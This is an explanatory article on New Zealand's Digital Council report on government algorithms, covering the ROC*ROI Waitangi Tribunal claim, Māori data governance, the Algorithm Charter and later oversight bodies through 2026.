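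Corrections altered ROC*ROI in 2004, before the Tribunal heard the claim that December. Corrections found that it could reduce the effect of ethnicity to zero and keep the tool's accuracy by adjusting the other variables. The Tribunal said, in a passage West and colleagues quote, that Corrections would otherwise have kept the ethnicity variable.

In October 2005 the Tribunal found no evidence that ROC*ROI caused prejudice to any Māori individual or group. It did find Treaty breaches in the lack of consultation with Māori communities about MaCRNs and in the monitoring of that tool. But it could not tell whether MaCRNs had caused prejudice, because nobody had a reliable way to measure its effects. It therefore recommended no remedy, though it considered an independent evaluation urgent. Claimants have little evidence of harm when an agency barely measures a tool's effects.

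West and colleagues argued that the change to ROC*ROI had only hidden the problem, because if the tool was as accurate as before, other variables must have been standing in for ethnicity. In a made-up example, the old score is 2 points per past conviction plus 4 points for being Māori, and Māori offenders average five convictions while others average three. The average scores are 14 and 6. If the new score removes the points for ethnicity and gives 4 points per conviction, the averages become 20 and 12. The gap is still 8 points, even though two people with the same record now get the same score.

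However, Hemopo reported that Māori offenders still got higher scores when he ran tests with identical details except for ethnicity. West and colleagues called this unsurprising, but the stand-in variables they cited can't produce different scores for two people whose other details are the same. Either ethnicity was still affecting the score, or something was wrong with the tests (Hemopo may have had an older version, for example). Anyone with access to the formula could check, which is a good argument for the audits the experts wanted.

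Hemopo later brought another claim, as VINE reported in *Waitangi Tribunal*. This time the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had breached its obligations by failing to prioritise reducing Māori reoffending. That finding concerned the Crown's efforts as a whole and doesn't settle whether the score is fair.

### The six actions

The Digital Council made one notable change to the list. West and colleagues had asked for the creation of a Māori values framework, and the Council added that someone should implement it. In practice, the actions would mean roughly the following:

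1. Build data and digital capacity in Māori communities and among Māori practitioners. Iwi would have more people able to question an agency's model or build their own.
2. Develop robust equity assessments for algorithms. Agencies would check how a system affects different groups as well as how accurate it is.
3. Ensure meaningful Māori participation when agencies assess their own algorithms. Officials would no longer rate the risks alone.
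4. Support collaborative partnership in governing projects and in developing and using algorithms. Māori would help choose the purpose and the data before officials settled the design.
5. Create and implement a Māori values framework and guidelines on tikanga (customary practice and values). Developers would have a standard to follow from design through to maintenance.
6. Explore uses of ADM that involve te reo, tikanga and mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge). Some projects would start from what Māori want to build.

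The Council repeated most of these in its proposals for community projects, the government team and the workforce. Only the values framework and participation in self-assessment are specific to Recommendation 5.

Equity assessment would have had plenty of issues to examine, such as those West and colleagues describe in nzRISK, a model that predicts the risk of death after surgery. Being Māori raises the predicted risk about as much as being nearly ten years older does for a patient of European or Asian descent. The prediction may well be accurate, since Māori have worse health outcomes. But if a hospital reduced its backlog by fast-tracking low-risk patients, Māori would tend to wait longer, and they already have specialist appointments less often. A hospital could also use the same score to give high-risk patients extra care. An assessment therefore has to cover how people use a score, and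 removing ethnicity from the formula won't necessarily help.

### Māori criticism of the Algorithm Charter

Māori participation in self-assessment matters partly because the Algorithm Charter depends heavily on agencies judging themselves. Te Mana Raraunga told the government that a voluntary charter was "insufficient to protect Māori rights and interests". It called for regulation with accountability, redress and Māori data governance at all levels. It also complained that the drafters assumed algorithms would be useful but gave no evidence that they were useful for Māori. The drafters said agencies would check for bias "periodically", but did not say how often, or what people could do if an agency found some.

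The final version improved on the draft by referring to the principles of the Treaty. But its drafters set Māori data sovereignty aside as a complex subject that needed separate consideration. West and colleagues found this unconvincing, because developers train these models on data. They also noticed that the commitment to a Māori perspective was stronger in te reo than in English. The te reo verb, *whakapūmau*, suggests maintaining that perspective throughout, whereas an agency could read the English "embedding" as something to do once.

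Self-assessment went wrong in one case, although that was a privacy assessment and not one under the Charter. The Department of Internal Affairs recorded that its facial recognition project involved highly sensitive information and several high risks. This matched the assessment form's description of a high-risk project, but the department rated it medium risk.

### Participation or authority?

A scale from *Te Ara Tika*, a set of Māori research ethics guidelines, helps show how much power the six actions would shift. Consultation is the minimum, engagement is good practice, and *kaitiaki*, which involves Māori governance and control, is best practice. West and colleagues described a 2013 ethics review of an MSD model for predicting child maltreatment. The reviewers considered only the two lower levels, calling Māori control "unobtainable" because a government department would run the system.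 Cindy Blackstock, a Canadian advocate for First Nations children, responded that Māori self-determination and free, prior and informed consent had to guide the answers to the ethical questions.

Most of the six actions seem to amount to engagement. Māori could take part in an assessment and still be overruled, and training helps people use authority without giving them any. Partnership in governance might go further, but that depends on who appoints the members and whether the Māori members can stop a project, which neither West and colleagues nor the Council specified. The projects involving Māori knowledge could transfer real control, though over something small.

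The experts had also asked for a strong Māori regulatory body. One suggestion was a digital iwi forum that would oversee the building of ADM systems and have the first right to build them. None of this is in the six actions. The Council is not solely to blame, because West and colleagues had already left these ideas out of their own recommendations, without explaining why. The ideas may not have been ready, since the experts thought regulation was too slow to be the main tool and were divided between central and local models.

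If Corrections had followed the six actions in 2004, Māori would have been involved when it adjusted ROC*ROI, and an equity assessment might have revealed any remaining gap. Corrections could still have decided to keep using the score.

### Māori data and AI governance since 2020

Iwi leaders and officials were already designing a Māori data governance model before the Council reported, so the model didn't originate in Recommendation 5. Stats NZ's *Co-designing Māori data governance* (2020) describes officials' work on it with the Data Iwi Leaders Group, part of the National Iwi Chairs Forum. Sixteen Crown agencies took part, according to Te Mana Raraunga's *Public Statements & Newsletters*.

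Kukutai, Campbell-Kamareira and colleagues (2023) went further in *Māori data governance model*, calling for changes to leadership, policy and law so that Māori could exercise authority over Māori data. They also wanted investment in a data system outside the public sector to give iwi and hapū sovereignty over their own data. Stats NZ's *Māori Data Governance and Māori data aspirations* (2023) described the model as intended for use across the public service, which is weaker than requiring agencies to use it.

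In 2024 Stats NZ and Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, released census data on people of Māori descent through Te Whata, a platform that iwi designed and run. Kumara Vine's *Census release on Te Whata important milestone for iwi data* reports that the two organisations called this a step in implementing the model. Iwi gained a direct role in publishing the data, but no say over the algorithms that agencies run on it. Storage also remains in dispute. The NZ Herald reported that the Data Iwi Leaders Group had challenged the government over moving data overseas, which agencies defended by citing security and cost.

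Researchers have also done work that resembles the proposed values framework. *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems* (O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) offers practical advice on applying Māori principles when designing and running algorithms. Daniel Wilson also co-wrote the Te Kotahi report, but this overlap doesn't show that the government acted on the Council's advice.

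Official practice is uneven. Data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* defines Māori data sovereignty as a right to collect data, own it and choose who uses it, which goes much further than anything in the Charter. But johnielb pointed out that the government's toolkit for assessing algorithms, released in December 2023, acknowledged no feedback from Māori data experts.

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga published its own framework for AI and urged agencies to adopt it. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) lists as safeguards regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges. Te Kāhui Raraunga also called for an independent monitoring body, a public register of algorithms and an overhaul of the Charter. Kirikowhai Mikaere, its lead technician, said Māori data sovereignty was "really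 not about restriction".

RNZ's story included no government reply. The central AI register that officials have promised by 2027 could meet one of Te Kāhui Raraunga's requests, although johnielb does not describe it as a response to them. For monitoring, johnielb found only an expert advisory panel with no oversight powers.

In August 2026, the Human Rights Commission also called for Te Tiriti and Māori data sovereignty to be central to how New Zealand develops and governs AI, according to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026). The Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* argued that the country should treat AI as infrastructure, with long-term planning and public accountability, rather than as a collection of separate products.

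## How government and commentators responded

The Data Ethics Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises agencies on new uses of data, spent its 3 December 2020 meeting reviewing a draft of the report. The panel normally publishes minutes, because they serve as its advice to agencies. It took none that day, according to Stats NZ's *Official Information Act request* (2022), so there is no official record of what the panel thought of the draft.

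### Support in principle

The minister, David Clark, launched the report at the University of Otago in April 2021. The Otago Daily Times reported that he supported all seven recommendations "in principle", which committed him to no budget, deadline or responsible agency. He argued mainly on economic grounds, saying that New Zealand could export "weightless" digital products only if people trusted the way it used and shared data. The Council had worried more about the people whom algorithms assess, though the two concerns can lead to the same policies.

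Stats NZ released the *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* in a set of papers after an official information request. Later papers in the set show that officials sent Clark a briefing on public trust in data and digital technology on 5 May 2021, less than three weeks after the launch. They cited the Council's report and a study of facial recognition as evidence of the need to give New Zealanders "greater assurances and protections".

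It is hard to tell what officials proposed, because Stats NZ blacked out all four things it asked Clark to agree to. One idea still readable is a practice manual for the Algorithm Charter, which Stats NZ would produce within its existing budget. Officials included biased algorithms, unexplained decisions and Māori data governance in the scope of the work, but excluded "software development and design for inclusion". Workshop participants had seen these as connected, since many thought helping to design a system was the way to make it fairer.

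By August, officials were briefing Clark on a possible data ethics commissioner. He asked them about a body like Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had about 50 staff and advised on the use of data and AI but was not a regulator. According to their reply of 16 September, Clark wanted a body with a strong public identity that would protect people from unethical uses of data and promote innovation, and that could grow into a regulator.

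Two of the options officials gave him are readable. The first was to review how existing institutions fitted together. The second was to strengthen the mandate of the Government Chief Data Steward, the official at Stats NZ who leads on data across government, and to set up monitoring and reporting on ethical practice. Officials admitted that the second option would not be very visible to the public.

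The readable parts of the September briefing do not mention the Digital Council. The briefing's list of functions, which includes best practice, expert advice and te ao Māori perspectives, overlaps with the Council's proposals, but officials could have taken much of it from the British centre. The readable parts of the two briefings also contain no formal response to the seven recommendations and no funding for them, though the redacted parts could contain both.

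### The Charter after a year

Stats NZ also hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the Algorithm Charter. The resulting *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) supports much of the Council's diagnosis. Agencies liked the Charter but were working through it in isolation, and most had done little more than list their algorithms and rate the risks. At least one agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms had not signed because it feared it could not afford to comply.

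Some agencies told the reviewers that the Charter's risk matrix was too easy to "game", since each agency rates itself. Some also thought another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm. Experts pointed out that people can take privacy complaints to the Privacy Commissioner, but that nobody has the same role for algorithms.

One of the Council's main complaints about the Charter was that it was voluntary, but Stats NZ had told the reviewers not to consider whether it should remain so. The reviewers still wrote that some greater enforcement might be necessary to keep public support. They suggested a public register of algorithms, updated every year, and asked the government to consider an oversight body. They also reported that some experts had suggested non-binding audits, like those Archives New Zealand carries out on public records.

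The reviewers recommended the Council's workshops as a useful example of how to measure public trust, although the Council published no scores.

### The end of the Council

The Council wanted its recommendations built into a national digital strategy. The government released the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa in 2022, and the Council helped shape its sections on trust and inclusion. Clark closed the Council late that year. Public Spectrum's *NZ's Digital Council to have a final meeting* reports his view that the government's digital work had been "disparate" when the Council began but had since come on "leaps and bounds", and that with the Strategy delivered it felt like an appropriate time to stop. He called the members "a real catalyst for change".

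A new Digital Executive Board, made up of the chief executives of four government departments and an independent adviser, would carry out the Strategy. The Board partly resembled the coordinating team the Council had asked for, and chief executives have far more authority than a small team would. But the Board's task was to deliver the Strategy, not the seven recommendations, and the Council had wanted its team to ensure that communities took part.

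In the report that Toi Āria published, the Council told Clark that it was not its style "to drop a report on your desk and walk away". But it moved on to digital inclusion in 2021 and innovation in 2022, and after that the Council no longer existed to follow up on its advice. Its website closed in August 2023, although the Department of Internal Affairs' page *Digital Council website* links to an archived copy.

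### The Interim Centre

The nearest thing to the Council's proposed hub came the next month, in July 2023, when Deborah Russell, by then the minister of statistics, asked her Cabinet colleagues to approve the work of an Interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In *Establishment of the Interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Office of the Minister of Statistics, 2023), she complained that there was no central, public-facing "first port of call" for questions about data-driven technology. The Council had said much the same about ADM more than two years earlier.

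Russell did not mention the Council in her paper, but the two are indirectly linked. The government had first announced a possible centre in the Digital Strategy's action plan, under the trust section that the Council helped to shape. Officials had also consulted more than 70 people from industry, universities, government and community organisations, as well as Māori data experts.

| | The Council's hub, first phase | The Interim Centre |
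|---|---|---|
| Subject | ADM in government | Data ethics generally, with some guidance for organisations outside government |
| Finding out which systems agencies use | Yes | Not in its work programme |
| Collecting frameworks and finding gaps | Yes | Yes |
| Public contact | Questions, concerns and complaints from anyone | Enquiries from companies and civil society |
| Monitoring and enforcement | To consider later | No power to set or enforce regulations |
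| Resources | A small team with proper funding | Four planned staff, paid from Stats NZ's existing budget |

The biggest difference is in the second row. A centre that collects ethics frameworks but not information about algorithms can advise agencies on good practice, but it can't help a visa applicant find out whether an algorithm was used to assess them. Stats NZ also wanted to find out whether a small centre could survive without further investment, whereas the Council had warned against trying to do the work with very little money.

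The Interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation formally began work on 21 September 2023. Russell had planned to report to Cabinet in July 2024 and then make the Centre permanent, with a wider mandate, but the government changed after the October 2023 election. The Centre has since dropped "Interim" from its name. It has probably not grown much, since its *About the Centre* still describes a small team that develops guidance and connects agencies with experts. The Centre's director, MacDonald, says in *Introducing The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* that Stats NZ houses and funds it.

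The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation relies on the Data Ethics Advisory Group for much of its expertise. In its March newsletter, the Centre (2026) advertised the group's advice to agencies as independent and free. However, an external review in 2020 found that relatively few agencies sought the group's advice or acted on it. If that is still true, the agencies that most need advice may be the least likely to ask for it.

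### A toolkit and a register

In December 2023 Stats NZ released a toolkit for algorithm impact assessments. An agency first answers a short set of questions to find out whether its system needs a full assessment. The *Algorithm Impact Assessment user guide* then covers subjects including unfair outcomes, partnership with Māori, community engagement and how to explain the system. The guide is much more detailed than the Charter's risk matrix, and it addresses many of the things workshop participants had asked about.

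Agencies don't seem to have used the assessment process much, at least in public. Johniel Bocacao, who has worked in data and policy for several government agencies, found that none had published a completed assessment two years later. In December 2025 he also searched every Charter signatory's website and found an agency-wide list of algorithms only on the Ministry of Justice's. An unpublished assessment can still improve a system, but he wrote that agencies introducing AI tools had assessed only the privacy risks. Canada, by contrast, requires its federal agencies to publish their assessments.

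The AI register that officials have promised by 2027 may not help the public much either. The New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI work programme* includes a "central repository of AI registries", which appears to be the same project. Its stated purpose is to help agencies share AI resources efficiently, and the programme doesn't mention publishing the registries. Participants in the Council's workshops wanted to see this information themselves. The register might also leave out older scoring tools such as ROC*ROI, depending on how officials define AI.

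The programme's overall aim is to speed up the use of AI in the public service. It includes an "assurance model" for managing risks, but the Council had started by asking what would make people comfortable before agencies went further. Responsibility for the programme is also changing. In April 2026 the government announced that the Government Chief Digital Officer's functions would move to a new agency (Mitchell, 2026, *New Government Digital Delivery Agency to cut NZD spending*).

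### Does New Zealand need new law?

On 21 April 2026 the Law Commission (2026) announced that it would review the government's use of automated decision-making (ADM) at the request of the minister of justice. It expected to start around the middle of the year. It said New Zealand "does not have overarching law, standards or guidance" specifically on how agencies should use ADM lawfully and consistently. Its president, Mark Hickford, said a "siloed approach" to legal risk leads to poor practice in some cases and needless caution in others.

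This is the most promising development so far for participants who wanted clear rules. The statement is surprising from an official body, since the Charter and the toolkit are both guidance on algorithms. The Commission may have meant that neither explains how to comply with the law. Its announcement focuses on legal risk to agencies and on giving them the confidence to invest, although Hickford also wanted decisions to be "lawful, transparent and fair".

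Bocacao, Knott and Lensen argued in March 2026, in *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, that existing legislation is adequate for government systems. They said the Official Information Act already requires enough openness about important automated decisions. They saw the problem as overlapping sets of guidance, one for algorithms and another for generative AI, and wanted the government to combine them.

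In *Moving in parallel*, Lala, Erwin and Gluckman (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion that September. They argued that agencies cannot keep public support if they design, assess and audit their own systems. They proposed an independent body with statutory powers to review high-impact uses of data and AI, keep a public register and recommend that agencies correct, pause or stop harmful systems.

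The two proposals deal with different failures. A right to information is of little use to someone who never learns that an algorithm was involved. Lala and colleagues' oversight body could look for problems that no individual would notice. However, it could only recommend changes, whereas Gavaghan and colleagues' regulator could have refused permission.

### The seven recommendations, one by one

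None of the recommendations has visibly happened in the form the Council proposed.

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 | Closest development |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fund community-led projects | No public sign | Te Whata, the iwi-run census platform, is similar but came from separate work |
| 2. Fund one team to apply all the frameworks | No public sign | MSD published its own process for developing models, which other agencies can reuse |
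| 3. Set up a central hub | Partly done by other means | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; the planned AI repository |
| 4. Work on private sector rules or best practice | Partly done by other means | Some official guidance for business |
| 5. Build systems from te ao Māori perspectives | Partly done by other means | The Māori data governance model; the toolkit's section on partnership with Māori |
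| 6. Build a diverse digital workforce | No public sign | The AI work programme offers training but sets no goals for diversity |
| 7. Raise leaders' digital skills | Partly done by other means | AI masterclasses for the top three tiers of public service leaders |

"Partly done" overstates the progress in some rows. For example, the masterclasses are about AI and innovation, but the Council also wanted senior leaders to learn about Te Tiriti and human rights. The table is also not evidence that the Council caused any of this progress. Work on the Māori data governance model had begun before the report came out, and the spread of generative AI would probably have led to training for leaders anyway.

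The table may also omit some work. In September 2021, for instance, officials told Clark that MSD was about to consult on a standard for automated decisions, and that the police had set up an independent panel to review their algorithms. Recommendation 2 was partly meant to make such work visible so that other agencies could copy it.

### Press, insiders and critics

The Otago Daily Times' launch story quoted only Clark and Pham. It named three of the seven recommendations, on Māori perspectives, a diverse workforce and better skills for leaders. It did not mention that the Council wanted the government to give communities money and control, or to set up a hub that could take complaints.

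Anna and Kelly Pendergrast brought the project to a wider audience with an essay for New Public. They warned that automation can make complexity "invisible and recourse impossible", which would add to existing inequities. The essay explains well why the workshops mattered, but it is an insiders' account because both had helped draft the report.

Brown and Pendergrast were insiders too. Anna Brown had led the Toi Āria team that ran the workshops. But in 2024 they wrote that the recommendations were "not directly implemented as suggested", and they doubted the value of consulting people when nothing changes as a result. This problem is especially serious for this project because Toi Āria had deliberately invited people with reasons to distrust the government. Asking for their advice and then doing little with it could make them more distrustful.

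A contributor to the July newsletter of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2026) made a similar complaint about community consultation in general. She wrote that officials ask people for their stories as evidence and then leave them out of solving the problem, which she called "extractive".

The harshest description comes from johnielb, who wrote that the government had "shelved" the report and dissolved the Council. He said this in passing, in a table about the Charter review, and did not go through the recommendations. "Shelved" seems fair for the community projects and the government team, but less so for the hub, because a weaker version exists and the Council had at least some influence on the strategy that led to it.

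His work is not entirely independent of the Council either, because one of his co-authors, Ali Knott, co-wrote the 2019 study with Gavaghan. Lala and colleagues are more independent. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, as the Council did, and find many of the same weaknesses in the Charter, but they do not cite the Council's report. They also rely on "social licence", the term the Council chose to avoid.
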